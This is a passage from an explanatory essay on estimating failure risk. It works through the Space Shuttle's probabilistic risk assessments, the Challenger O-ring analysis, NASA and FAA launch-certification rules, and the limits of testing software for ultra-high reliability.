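Real assessments have thousands of such steps, which analysts organise in diagrams. An event tree starts from a fault and branches at each later step into success or failure. A fault tree starts from a system's failure and works back to the parts that could cause it. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, describes a Shuttle model that used both, with contributions from almost 200 engineers, astronauts and others. The model estimated the average risk of losing the vehicle and crew at 1 in 85 per mission, with a 90 percent range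 from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123.

The model also ranked the dangers. Strikes by tiny meteoroids and orbital debris were the largest, at 1 in 277, nearly a third of the total risk. Next were a catastrophic main engine failure (1 in 652), debris hitting the heat shield during the climb (1 in 840) and crew error on the way home (1 in 1,220). Of these four, only debris during the climb ever destroyed a Shuttle, so counting losses could not have produced this ranking.

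### Why NASA avoided the numbers before 1986

NASA had tried numerical risk assessment during the Apollo programme. General Electric calculated a less than 5 percent chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely. Haggai Cohen, then NASA's deputy chief engineer, told IEEE Spectrum that the agency's administrator feared "irreparable harm" if the numbers became public and disbanded the effort. After that, Cohen said, NASA "studiously stayed away" from such work.

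Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, blame analysts for handling uncertainty by using a cautious failure rate for each subsystem instead of an average one. The caution compounded across subsystems. Suppose a mission needs 300 parts to work, and each actually fails 1 time in 1,000. The chance of success is 74 percent, but an analyst who cautiously enters 1 in 100 for every part would calculate 5 percent.

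The method also went against engineers' usual practice. They made parts safe by designing them for more than the expected load, and a safety factor of two does not translate into any particular failure probability. Will Willoughby, who ran reliability and safety for Apollo, told IEEE Spectrum that "statistics don't count for anything". He argued that a test is only a snapshot under particular conditions and can give false confidence. This is a good reason to distrust a failure probability estimated from tests of a valve in a warm workshop, but engineers' judgment about that valve has the same weakness.

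NASA rated parts qualitatively, by the worst consequence of a failure and not by its probability. Engineers labeled a part Criticality 1 if its failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle, 2 if it could end the mission, and 3 for anything less. They added an R if the part had a backup. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, part of a 1988 review, gives an example of two invented parts in which these labels would have ranked the safer part as more critical. The safer part has no backup, but it rarely fails and its failures rarely have the worst consequence, so its risk is 1 in 100,000. The other part has a backup, but crews check the backup only every third flight, and its risk is about 1 in 1,700.

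Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that a review after the Challenger accident increased the list of critical items from 2,369 to 4,686. With a list that long, NASA needed a way to decide what to fix first. Two pilot assessments then found that parts below Criticality 1 could account for up to 30 percent of the risk.

### The Shuttle estimates side by side

Despite this reluctance, several organisations estimated the Shuttle's risk. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) collects most of the results.

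| Date | Study | Method | Chance of losing a Shuttle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–82 | J. H. Wiggins Co. | Rocket records, with booster risk lowered by judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | IEEE Spectrum |
| 1983 | Weatherwax and Colglazier | Records of earlier solid-fuel rockets | 1 in 35 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| 1988 | Planning Research Corp. | Accident scenarios, from launch to release of the payload | 1 in 78, within a factor of 2 | IEEE Spectrum |
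| 1995 | First assessment of a whole mission | Fault trees and event trees | 1 in 131 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| 1998 | Limited-scope assessment | Risk model of part of the vehicle's hazards | 1 in 234 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| After 1998 | Full-scope assessments | Fault trees and event trees | 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| 2009 | Revised full-scope assessment | Fault trees and event trees | 1 in 85 | Hamlin and colleagues |

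(Benjamin and colleagues date the 1 in 131 to 1985, apparently a misprint. Paté-Cornell and Dillon date the first comprehensive assessment to 1995 and give its range as 1 in 76 to 1 in 230, and 1 in 131 is almost exactly in the middle of that range on a ratio scale.)

The Wiggins study shows how little a calculation can mean if someone has chosen the inputs. Its author found that earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between 1 time in 59 and 1 time in 34. The committee overseeing the contract decided that the Shuttle's boosters would be better, because some of the records were 10 to 20 years old, and told the author to assume 1 in 1,000 for each booster. It then added a second figure of 1 in 10,000, citing improvements made so that the boosters could carry people. (Two boosters at 1 in 1,000 each already come to 1 in 500, which is worse than the study's worst figure for the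 whole vehicle.)

Weatherwax and Colglazier reanalysed the data for the Air Force and complained that the low figures had "no quantitative justification at all". IEEE Spectrum quotes their estimate of the booster failure rate as around 1 in 100, so the 1 in 35 in the table probably covers a broader category of failure. They reached both figures by treating the old records as evidence, and both were far closer to what happened than the ones the committee preferred.

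The assessments of the 1990s were much more detailed, but the added detail did not raise their estimates of risk. The 1995 study left out a number of parts assumed to add little risk, as well as some outside causes, such as meteoroid strikes on anything except the heat-shield tiles, and these omissions can only have lowered its estimate of the total risk.

### The risk in hindsight

Near the end of the programme, NASA used its latest model to work out what the risk had been all along. The model included everything engineers had learned from 30 years of flights and two accidents. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk had not improved appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps, mostly after the accidents, by almost a factor of ten in all. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss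 of Crew Errors*, gives the study's figures as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for one of the last. (A Florida Today report reproduced by Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, has slightly higher early figures, 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.)

Benjamin and colleagues describe the largest changes in the shuttle's risk. Redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40 percent. In 1998 it rose by about 80 percent, because NASA had stopped using Freon to apply foam insulation to the fuel tank and more foam began to come off and hit the vehicle. Yet the limited-scope assessment that year gave the lowest risk estimate since Challenger, 1 in 234. Changes after Columbia cut the risk by about 35 percent.

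These estimates may be somewhat too high. If the risk per flight was between 1 in 10 and 1 in 12, the chance of 24 straight successes before Challenger was only 8 to 12 percent. At 1 in 12, about 2.1 losses would be expected in the first 25 flights. Even if all 110 later flights had been as safe as the last ones, they would add 1.2 more, for a total of about 3.3, compared with the two Shuttles NASA lost. The difference is too small to reject the study, but it suggests that engineers who have just seen two accidents may overcorrect.

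Three years before Challenger, Weatherwax and Colglazier estimated the Shuttle's risk at 1 in 35. John Shannon later told Florida Today, when he was Shuttle programme manager, that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, but that is true only of the exact figure.

### Risks that the models left out

Benjamin and colleagues used the retrospective model to estimate how much risk a thorough assessment would have missed. In the list of accident sequences, they replaced the figures for booster failure and debris strikes with the much lower ones analysts would have used if the two accidents had never happened. Just before flight 25, the real risk came out at about five times what such an assessment would have found. Before flight 87, it was still about three times as high.

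The difference between a vehicle's real risk and its assessed risk is called unknown and underappreciated risk. Most of the Shuttle's was underappreciated, since engineers knew that foam fell off and seals eroded but did not think either would destroy the vehicle. If the real risk was about 1 in 10 before flight 25, a full assessment would have given about 1 in 50. That estimate would have badly underrated both eventual causes of disaster, but it would still have been 2,000 times the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000.

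The ratio was about ten for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, and about three for Atlas. It was close to one for Delta because its designers had replaced the parts that failed on its predecessor, Thor. The result is similar for nuclear power. A 1975 study predicted one core meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, and the world has had three in about 15,000, four times the predicted rate.

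Benjamin and colleagues use these cases to derive a rule for new systems, which is to add a margin to the modelled risk. For a cautious design with no schedule pressure, the margin is about equal to the modelled risk, which doubles the total. For new technology developed in a hurry by an organisation that puts cost first, the margin can be nine times the modelled risk, for a total of ten times. The categories rest on a handful of programmes, and someone who knows how a programme turned out can easily decide that its managers were in a hurry. Even the largest margin would have been too small for the retired rocket that Guarro described, which failed about 20 times as often as its designers had predicted.

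They also find that the total failure rate typically halves in about 40 flights early in a launcher's life, because engineers fix each hidden fault once it appears. This is faster than the power-law growth in Duane's model, and it cannot continue for long, since the risk would fall a thousandfold in 400 flights. Benjamin and colleagues treat the risk as having levelled off after about 125 flights, if the record supports it. A smooth curve is also misleading for the Shuttle, because Hamlin's steps came from particular repairs and one of them went up.

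Much of what the models miss is human error, as Guarro's database also suggests. *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, by Williams, Ross and Nieberding, reviewed more than 50 failures of rockets, spacecraft and other large systems and found that human causes far outweighed faulty parts. In 1999, for example, a Titan 4 left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered an exponent in its software as zero instead of one. Software checkers missed the error, the tests used default values instead of the flight values, and launch-site staff noticed something odd but did not follow it up.

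### Damage on flights that succeeded

A near failure, such as a flight that lands with a badly burned seal, is more informative than a plain success because it lets analysts split the chance of a loss into two factors:

chance of loss = chance of damage × chance that damage leads to a loss

Damage is more common than loss, so even a short flight record can give a reasonable estimate of how often damage occurs. The probability that damage leads to loss is harder to estimate, but test results and engineering knowledge can often put limits on it.

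The best-known example is the Shuttle's booster seals. Each booster had three joints that workers assembled at the launch site, so there were six on every flight. A primary rubber O-ring sealed each joint, with a second one behind it as a backup. Engineers could inspect the boosters from 23 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last; the other pair sank. Of the 138 primary O-rings in these joints, hot gas had eroded seven and leaked past two others.

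The damage occurred on seven flights, including all four launched below 65°F but only three of the 19 launched in warmer weather. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250. NASA therefore had strong evidence of a serious cold-weather problem before any flight had been lost.

The night before the Challenger launch, with near-freezing temperatures forecast, engineers and managers discussed the O-rings in a three-hour teleconference. They looked mainly at the flights with damage, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. The link between cold and damage appears only when the undamaged flights are included, because all 16 of those took off at 66°F or above. A University of Waterloo handout uses the case to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

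Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published a statistical analysis of these flights in 1989, and the National Academies set out a closely related calculation. It starts with a logistic curve for the probability q that a primary O-ring erodes at a joint temperature of t degrees Fahrenheit:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

At 31°F, the temperature predicted for the joints, q is 95 percent. At 60°F it is 13 percent. The rest is an accident sequence like the one for the two valves:

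| Step | At 31°F | At 60°F | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas erodes the primary ring | 95% | 13% | 7 of 138 rings, fitted to temperature |
| Gas leaks past the eroded ring | 29% | 29% | 7 of 24 eroded rings, including another type of joint |
| Gas erodes the backup ring | 29% | 29% | 2 of 7 leaks |
| The eroded backup ring fails | 29% | 29% | None, so assumed to match the primary ring |
| At least one of six joints fails | 13% | 2% | |

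The last row agrees with Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, who estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure as at least 13 percent at 31°F and at least 2 percent at 60°F. Waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the risk by more than 80 percent.

The erosion estimate for 31°F is an extrapolation. The coldest earlier Shuttle launch was at 53°F, and there are no data on whether the curve keeps its shape for another 22 degrees below that. The National Academies acknowledge that this adds considerable uncertainty, and give a 90 percent interval of 50 to 100 percent for the probability of erosion at 31°F. Even the lower end implies a 7 percent chance of disaster, which is far too high to launch people.

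The estimate for the backup ring is a bigger weakness in the calculation. Nobody had seen a backup fail, so the 29 percent failure probability in the fourth row is close to a guess. The overall risk at 31°F would be about 2 percent if an eroded backup failed 5 percent of the time, and 39 percent if it always failed. Managers at NASA and at Thiokol, which made the boosters, considered the joint redundant because the backup had sealed whenever the primary ring had leaked. However, gas had reached and eroded the backup only twice, and two successes are consistent with a failure probability of up to 78 percent. In July 1985, a Thiokol engineer had warned that whether the backup would hold in such a case was a "jump ball".

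The statisticians also knew which part had failed before they chose what to analyse, whereas in 1985 the O-rings were one of thousands of critical items. Still, Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite work by Kaplan showing that a Bayesian analysis of the near failures before Challenger could have indicated a much higher risk than the official estimate.

Near failures also gave warning of the foam problem. By the early 1990s the Shuttle had lost two heat-shield tiles in flight, without damage to the skin underneath. Paté-Cornell and a colleague modelled what might have happened if the tiles had come off elsewhere. They attributed about 10 percent of the Shuttle's total risk to the tiles on its underside, and 85 percent of that to 15 percent of the tiles. They also found that foam insulation from the fuel tank could knock tiles off. Different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles, and nobody had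 made the connection until a chemical analysis of the cavity left by a lost tile. About ten years later, tank insulation broke the edge of Columbia's wing.

Some dangerous faults leave no damage to inspect. In June 1984, a Shuttle's engines shut down on the pad six seconds before liftoff. Engineers found a month later that its software could leave a delay between the "arm" and "fire" commands for dropping the boosters, and a test in August showed that the hardware would not work correctly after such a delay. Orr puts the chance of the delay at 1 in 6 and says the crew would have had about four seconds to switch to the backup software. NASA fixed the fault before the Shuttle flew in August. A flight log would not include the fault or the near failure, because the June flight never took place.

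### Checking models against flights

Hamlin and colleagues say that their 2009 estimate of 1 in 85 "highly agrees with flight history", which was two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. This agreement is weak support for the model, although a large difference would have been worrying. The analysts already knew about both accidents when they built the model, and two losses in 129 flights are compatible with a loss rate anywhere from about 1 in 360 to 1 in 21, using a one-sided 95 percent limit at each end.

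Flights are better at exposing a model that is very wrong. If the Wiggins study's range was right, the chance of a loss in the first 25 flights was between 0.25 and 2.5 percent. By contrast, the 1998 figure of 1 in 234 gives an 11 percent chance of two or more losses in 135 flights, so the Shuttle's full flight record was not enough to rule it out.

A model can estimate the effect of a repair before there are enough flights to measure it. After Columbia, NASA reduced the loss of foam and gave crews ways to inspect and repair the heat shield or wait for rescue. In the model, these changes reduced the risk from ascent debris from 1 in 250 to 1 in 840. Confirming an improvement of that size by counting accidents would have taken thousands of flights, far more than the few the Shuttle had left.

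For a new rocket, an analyst can turn the model's estimate into a prior and update it with the flight record. If the model gives a risk of 1 in 500, multiplying by five, as the Shuttle's history suggests, gives 1 in 100, which the analyst might represent as a Beta(1, 99) prior. After 20 successful flights, the estimate falls to 1 in 120. If one of the 20 fails instead, it rises to 1 in 60. An analyst who had used the model's 1 in 500 without adjustment, as a Beta(1, 499) prior, would estimate only 1 in 260 after that same failure.

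## How many flights agencies ask for before they trust a rocket

NASA, the US military and the FAA have written rules for deciding whether a rocket's flights, tests and risk estimates are good enough for a launch. For its most valuable uncrewed spacecraft, NASA asks for 14 successful flights in a row, or as few as three if its own engineers examine the rocket closely. The FAA will license a rocket that has never flown.

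### NASA's 14 flights

The 14-flight rule comes from a policy directive that NASA (2008) amended in 2012. It sorts rockets into three risk categories, and 14 consecutive successes put a rocket in the lowest. NASA describes such a record as 95 percent demonstrated reliability at 50 percent confidence. This is because a rocket that is exactly 95 percent reliable has about an even chance of 14 straight successes:

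0.95¹⁴ = 0.49

At 95 percent confidence, the same 14 flights demonstrate a reliability of only 81 percent. A rocket that fails 1 time in 10 has a 23 percent chance of passing on the first attempt. If it can restart the count after each failure, it will pass after an average of 34 flights.

The directive has been amended but is still in force, and NASA's list of directives gives its expiry date as May 2028. A 2023 NASA fact sheet repeats the 95 percent figure but omits the 50 percent confidence level, so a reader could easily think the agency had demonstrated much more than it has.

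The fact sheet also lists which rockets each class of mission may use. Class A missions, such as the Europa Clipper probe to one of Jupiter's moons, may fly only on low-risk rockets. Class B and C missions may also use medium-risk ones. Class D missions, such as the small TROPICS storm-watching satellites, may fly on a rocket's first launch or on a rocket that NASA hasn't certified.

It makes economic sense to require a more reliable rocket for a more expensive payload. Suppose a probe costs $2 billion, a small satellite costs $10 million, and the choice is between a rocket that fails 1 time in 5 and one that fails 1 time in 20. The better rocket cuts the expected loss by $300 million for the probe but by only $1.5 million for the small satellite, which may be less than the difference in launch price. A rocket also needs payloads for its first 14 flights before it can have a 14-flight record.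 NASA has bought launches on rockets before they first flew, partly to learn about them.

### Replacing flights with reviews

A rocket can reach the low-risk category with fewer than 14 flights if NASA examines it more thoroughly. The table gives the routes in the 2012 text. The reliability columns assume that none of the rocket's flights failed.

| Category | Successful flights | Reliability at 50% confidence | Reliability at 95% confidence | Main NASA checks |
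|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 14 in a row | 95% | 81% | Documents and flight data |
| Low risk | 6, at least 3 in a row | 89% | 61% | Audits, a design review, independent checks of the maker's analyses |
| Low risk | 3, at least 2 in a row | 79% | 37% | Audits, independent checks, review boards for the subsystems, a search of the whole vehicle for causes of failure |
| Medium risk | 6 in a row | 89% | 61% | Documents and flight data |
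| Medium risk | 3, at least 2 in a row | 79% | 37% | Audits, a design review, independent checks of the maker's analyses |
| Medium risk | 1 | 50% | 5% | Audits, review boards for the subsystems, an independent check of the loads on rocket and payload |
| High risk | none | – | – | Audits, hazard analysis, ground tests |

The three-flight route to the low-risk category replaces 11 flights with reviews. To see how good the reviews have to be, suppose again that sound rockets fail 1 time in 50 and flawed ones 1 time in 4. Eleven more successes would favour a sound rocket over a flawed one by 19 to 1:

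(0.98 / 0.75)¹¹ = 19

A review that passed every sound rocket would have to catch about 95 percent of the flawed ones to provide as much evidence as the 11 flights. But if the flawed rockets fail 1 time in 20, the 11 flights favour a sound one by only 1.4 to 1, and a review could match that by catching 3 in 10 flawed rockets. Reviews are therefore a reasonable substitute for flights when a rocket may be moderately unreliable, because a few more flights would provide little evidence either way.

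In reviews, engineers also look for mistakes in design and production, which Guarro found cause the overwhelming majority of launch failures. They can find such mistakes on paper, but people miss some, as the software checkers did with the wrong exponent on the Titan 4.

NASA argues that its checks make the real confidence "appreciably higher" than 50 percent, because the calculation uses only whether each flight succeeded or failed. On every route except the high-risk one, the agency also compares flight data with predictions, so it could notice a rocket that barely reached orbit. The argument is sound, but the directive doesn't include an estimate of how much higher the confidence is, which would require knowing how many flawed rockets the reviews catch.

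Most of the confidence may come from the reviews. The engineer in the earlier example was 90 percent confident before any flights that a rocket fails at most 1 time in 100. With the worst prior that fits this belief, the engineer would be 91 percent confident after three successes, and 94 percent confident after 14, that it fails at most 1 time in 20.

### How NASA counts

NASA counts flights of a "common launch vehicle configuration", meaning the same combination of core stages. It ignores strap-on boosters, so flights with two boosters and flights with six count toward the same total. Cross and Vesely instead treated each booster configuration as a new rocket. NASA considers a flight successful if it met the main requirements of its mission. Vulcan's two flights with broken booster nozzles would count, although NASA also requires the company to resolve every anomaly.

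The shorter routes require a certain number of successes but don't limit the number of failures. Vulcan's first four flights succeeded and its fifth failed, so it would still have enough successes for the three-flight route to the low-risk category. It would not qualify without an investigation, because NASA has to evaluate how the company resolved the failure.

On the 14-flight route, a failure caused by a part with enough previous flight history doesn't automatically break the run of successes. But 14 successes and one such failure demonstrate 89 percent reliability at 50 percent confidence, which is the figure NASA gives for a medium-risk rocket. A certified rocket can also keep its certificate after a failure if a review board agrees with the diagnosis and the repair.

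In the 2005 version of the matrix, NASA opened the three- and six-flight routes to the low-risk category only to companies that already had a rocket in it. Everyone else needed 14 flights. NASA had dropped the restriction on new companies by 2012. This helped them compete, but in the FAA's data, a developer's experience is one of the better predictors of whether an early flight will fail.

The US military adopted much the same approach in 2011, when the Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, agreed with NASA on a strategy for certifying new launchers. All three start from NASA's matrix and payload classes. Each decides how much weight to give the various considerations, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics.

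In practice, the military has accepted very short flight records. The Space Force certified Vulcan in March 2025 after two flights, even though a nozzle broke on the second. Two successes demonstrate 71 percent reliability at 50 percent confidence, or 22 percent at 95 percent confidence, so the case for trusting Vulcan with a spy satellite had to rest on engineering evidence.

### Protecting people on the ground

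The FAA licenses commercial launches to protect the public, and leaves the payload to its owner. eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, from the online edition of the federal rules, limits the expected number of casualties among the general public to 1 in 10,000 per launch. The limit for any one member of the public is 1 in a million. Expected casualties are the product of two factors:

expected casualties = chance of failure × average casualties if the rocket fails

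A rocket that usually fails can meet the limit if it flies over empty ocean. The operator still has to estimate the probability of failure, and the FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) describes one acceptable method.

If a rocket has flown fewer than twice, the method relies on the first and second flights of similar rockets. Between 1980 and 2002, developers that had never had a successful launch failed on 8 of 11 attempts, while experienced developers failed on 5 of 18. If experience made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in favour of the experienced developers would occur only about 2 percent of the time. (It doesn't take much to be experienced. Two successes in two flights of an earlier rocket would be enough.)

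The FAA sets its starting estimate of a rocket's failure rate at the upper end of a 60 percent confidence range, which leaves a 20 percent chance of error on each side. This raises the estimate from 73 to about 86 percent for a newcomer and from 28 to about 40 percent for an experienced developer.

After the second flight, the estimate of the failure probability p comes from a table based on the rocket's own record. For eight successes in eight flights, the upper limit is 0.18, the value of p at which (1 − p)⁸ equals 0.2. The lower limit is zero, and the reference value is the midpoint, 0.09.

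| Flight record | Reference value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 successes | 0.28 | 0 to 0.55 |
| 4 successes (Vulcan before its failure) | 0.17 | 0 to 0.33 |
| 4 successes, 1 failure (Vulcan after it) | 0.27 | 0.04 to 0.49 |
| 8 successes | 0.09 | 0 to 0.18 |
| 6 successes, 2 failures | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.46 |
| 10 successes | 0.07 | 0 to 0.15 |

The FAA also accepts Laplace's uniform prior, which gives nearly the same failure probability, 0.10 after eight successes. A lower estimate lets an operator fly where a crash would do more harm. The limit is an average of about 1 casualty per 8,600 failures when the estimate is 0.86, and rises to 1 per 900 when it is 0.09.

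An operator can argue for a different value within the range, for instance because it has fixed the cause of a failure, and the FAA can raise the estimate if it finds poor quality control. For a rocket that has never failed, the table's range extends down to zero, so only the FAA's judgment limits how low an estimate the operator can argue for.

This method replaced a cruder proposal from 2000, which would have assigned every rocket a failure probability of 0.31 for its first 15 flights and 0.10 for the next 15. After that, operators would have used the observed failure rate, which would be zero for a rocket with no failures in 30 flights. Independent reviewers of the 2005 guide found parts of it less rigorous than classical statistics, but thought there was too little data on new rockets for full rigour. They liked that it was simple and tended to be cautious.

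The FAA also defines failure differently from a satellite owner. Its definition includes any anomaly that could bring a stage or its debris down on the Earth, on that mission or a later one, even if the payload reached its orbit. If Vulcan's two broken nozzles counted under this definition, the rocket's record would be three failures in five flights, and the reference value would rise from 0.27 to 0.58.

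The rules are much stricter about the system that destroys or shuts down an off-course rocket. Where a failure could cause more than 0.01 expected casualties, eCFR requires the onboard part of this system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. By the rule of three, that corresponds to about 3,000 trials without a failure, a standard a company can approach by testing and analysing components on the ground. The FAA can tolerate an unreliable rocket partly because it requires such a reliable destruct system. If a rocket fails 1 time in 4 and its onboard destruct system independently fails 1 time in 1,000, both fail on 1 flight in 4,000.

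Operators can instead show that the rocket has "sufficient demonstrated reliability" for a given phase of flight. The rules don't specify how many flights this takes, but the FAA must agree that the reliability is sufficient.

### The 2025 draft

In the 2005 table, a newcomer's estimated probability of failure starts at 86 percent but drops to 28 percent after two successes, the same as for an experienced developer. Oddly, the estimate then no longer reflects the record of other newcomers.

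New draft guidance on this part of the Code of Federal Regulations would change that. It says the table is "not a preferred method" because it ignores what is already known about the vehicle or its operator. It recommends a Bayesian update, in which the records of similar rockets keep counting until the rocket's own record is long enough to be demonstrably different. The difference can be large. Start with the Jeffreys prior, give the old record of 8 failures in 11 full weight, and add four successes by the new rocket. The estimate is 53 percent, against 17 percent in the table. For an experienced developer it is 24 percent. (Full weight is probably too much for rockets that are only roughly similar, and the draft lets operators reduce it.)

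In the draft's newer data, new operators failed on 19 of 67 first and second flights of new rockets, or 28 percent, compared with 73 percent in the older data. The FAA split the 67 flights into three risk groups, according to whether the operator had ever built a rocket and whether the engine was brand new. The high-risk group had 10 failures in 14 flights, about the same rate as the newcomers in 2005. The medium-risk group had 4 failures in 27 flights and the low-risk group had 5 in 26, so the FAA concludes that the data don't support separating those two.

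Some of the advice addresses arguments that companies make after a failure. Repairs are a normal part of a rocket's development, so they usually should not make its earlier flights count for less, though a substantially redesigned stage can. The predicted failure probability should not normally be lower than the rocket's own failure rate, and a risk assessment built up from components is acceptable only if it agrees with the flight history. An operator in the position of NASA's managers in 1985 would have had difficulty justifying a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 under that last condition.

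Another proposal is weaker. After a failure, the operator compares the number of flights since the previous failure with 1/(1.5 × p), where p is the predicted failure probability, and reconsiders its method if the number is smaller. With p at 8 percent, the threshold is about eight flights. But a rocket that does fail 8 percent of the time has a 49 percent chance of failing again within eight flights, so the operator would reconsider its method about half the time even if the prediction were correct. The draft calls the comparison a checkpoint, and it is too unreliable to be much more than that.

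The FAA announced the draft in August 2025 and invited comments until 24 September (FAA, 2025). It does not appear to have published a final version.

### Flying people

NASA sets its strictest limits for flights with a crew, which are also the flights it can repeat least often. Its overall limit for a commercial mission to the space station is usually given as one loss of crew in 270, stricter than the 1 in 200 that Wall reported. Demonstrating 1 in 270 with 95 percent confidence would take 808 missions without a loss. At the 50 percent confidence that NASA accepts for a probe, it would take 187 missions, or more than 90 years at two missions a year. NASA can therefore check this limit only with a risk assessment.

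Before astronauts flew on Falcon 9 in 2020, NASA wanted seven successful launches of the design that would carry them, with no further significant changes. Because SpaceX changed its rockets so often, freezing the design made the seven flights closer to repeated trials of the same rocket. On their own, seven successes demonstrate 91 percent reliability at 50 percent confidence and 65 percent at 95 percent confidence. A rocket that fails on 1 launch in 10 would succeed seven times in a row nearly half the time.

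An escape system greatly reduces the risk to the crew, but seven successful flights still aren't enough to demonstrate that the risk meets NASA's requirement. If the system saves the crew in 85 percent of rocket failures, as Everett and Dezfuli assumed, seven successful flights limit the chance of losing a crew during the climb to about 1 in 19 at 95 percent confidence. NASA required 1 in 1,000 for that part of the mission. The rest of the evidence for the rocket's safety came from earlier Falcon 9 flights, ground tests and engineering reviews.

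A crewed rocket needs seven flights, half the 14 required on the longest route for a valuable probe, even though the lives of a crew matter more. The lower count is defensible because the 14 flights can replace most of the reviews for a probe's rocket, whereas a crewed rocket has to pass the reviews whatever its flight record. But an astronaut then depends more than a probe does on the reviewers having found the important faults.

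The Space Launch System had an even shorter record, with one uncrewed flight before Artemis 2, a crewed mission around the Moon. One success demonstrates a reliability of 50 percent at 50 percent confidence, or 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. NASA's directive on launcher risk applies only to uncrewed payloads and excludes the Space Launch System. If the directive had applied, one flight could have qualified the rocket as medium risk at best, which would not have been enough for it to launch Europa Clipper to Jupiter.

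There were reasons to think the rocket was safer than its flight record suggested. Its main engines came from the Space Shuttle, its boosters were developed from the Shuttle's, and the capsule had an escape system. But before the launch, officials declined to say how safe they thought it was overall.

The FAA's method does not apply to Artemis 2 either, but it gives some idea of how little two flights establish. For an experienced developer with one flight behind it, the cautious starting estimate is a 40 percent chance of failure. After Artemis 2 brought its crew home, the FAA's table would give the next flight a 28 percent chance of failure, with a range from zero to 55 percent.

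## The same limit in software and driverless cars

The Space Launch System took three and a half years to make two flights. An airliner's flight-control computer handles about 10 inputs a second, so in 12 minutes it completes as many trials as the world has attempted orbital launches since 1957. At that rate, successful trials quickly lower the upper limit on the failure rate. But the acceptable failure rate for an airliner's software, or for a car, is also far lower than for a rocket.

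### One failure in a billion hours

The usual requirement for an airliner's critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years from just one of an aircraft's many critical systems.

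Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how much testing such a target would take. Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are present from the start. But nobody can predict which inputs will arrive or when, so failures occur as if at random. If each input causes a failure with probability p and K inputs arrive every hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

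1 − (1 − p)^(K × t)

The same repeated-trials model applies to software, with each input counted as a trial instead of each flight. To keep the chance of failure on a 10-hour flight below one in a billion, software that receives 10 inputs a second needs a probability of failure per input, p, below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A faster computer would complete more trials per hour but also have more chances to fail on each flight, so the hours of testing required would stay the same.

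A computer that just met the target of one failure in a billion hours would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before it failed. By the rule of three, demonstrating the target at 95 percent confidence would take three times as long. Butler and Finelli's example, one failure in a billion 10-hour flights, is ten times stricter. The average wait for a first failure would be 1.14 million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

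Testing can work for a system that acts rarely. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing in the same example takes only 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually have more to compute for each input, and that testers also have to check whether every answer is right. An airliner's controls must respond to inputs far more often than once a day, so they can't be tested this quickly.

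Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the testing enough either. Butler and Finelli reanalysed an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 repairs, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

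### Three versions of the same program

Engineers can avoid testing a whole rocket by multiplying the failure probabilities of a valve and its backup. The software equivalent is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the computer use the majority result.

Suppose each of three software versions fails on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, at least two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in any hour. Testers could check each version's failure rate in about five weeks.

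Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the same system could have as much as a 1 in 100 chance of failing in an hour. Assuming independence can therefore change the answer by a factor of a million, and checking that assumption takes about as much testing as the whole system would have needed. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in 3 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would still have a 92 percent chance of finding no joint failure.

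Experiments on less reliable programs suggest that versions do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team. Suppose the teams work separately, 1 input in 1,000 is hard, and each version fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on 1 input in 2,000. Independence would predict that two given versions fail together on 1 input in 4 million, but they do so on 1 in 4,000.

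Having several versions probably still helps. Littlewood and Strigini conclude from the experiments that it improves reliability, though by much less than it would if the versions failed independently.

### What a failure-free history says about longer operation

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what engineers can conclude from software that has never failed. Starting from a prior meant to represent complete ignorance, they find that after T hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

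T / (T + t)

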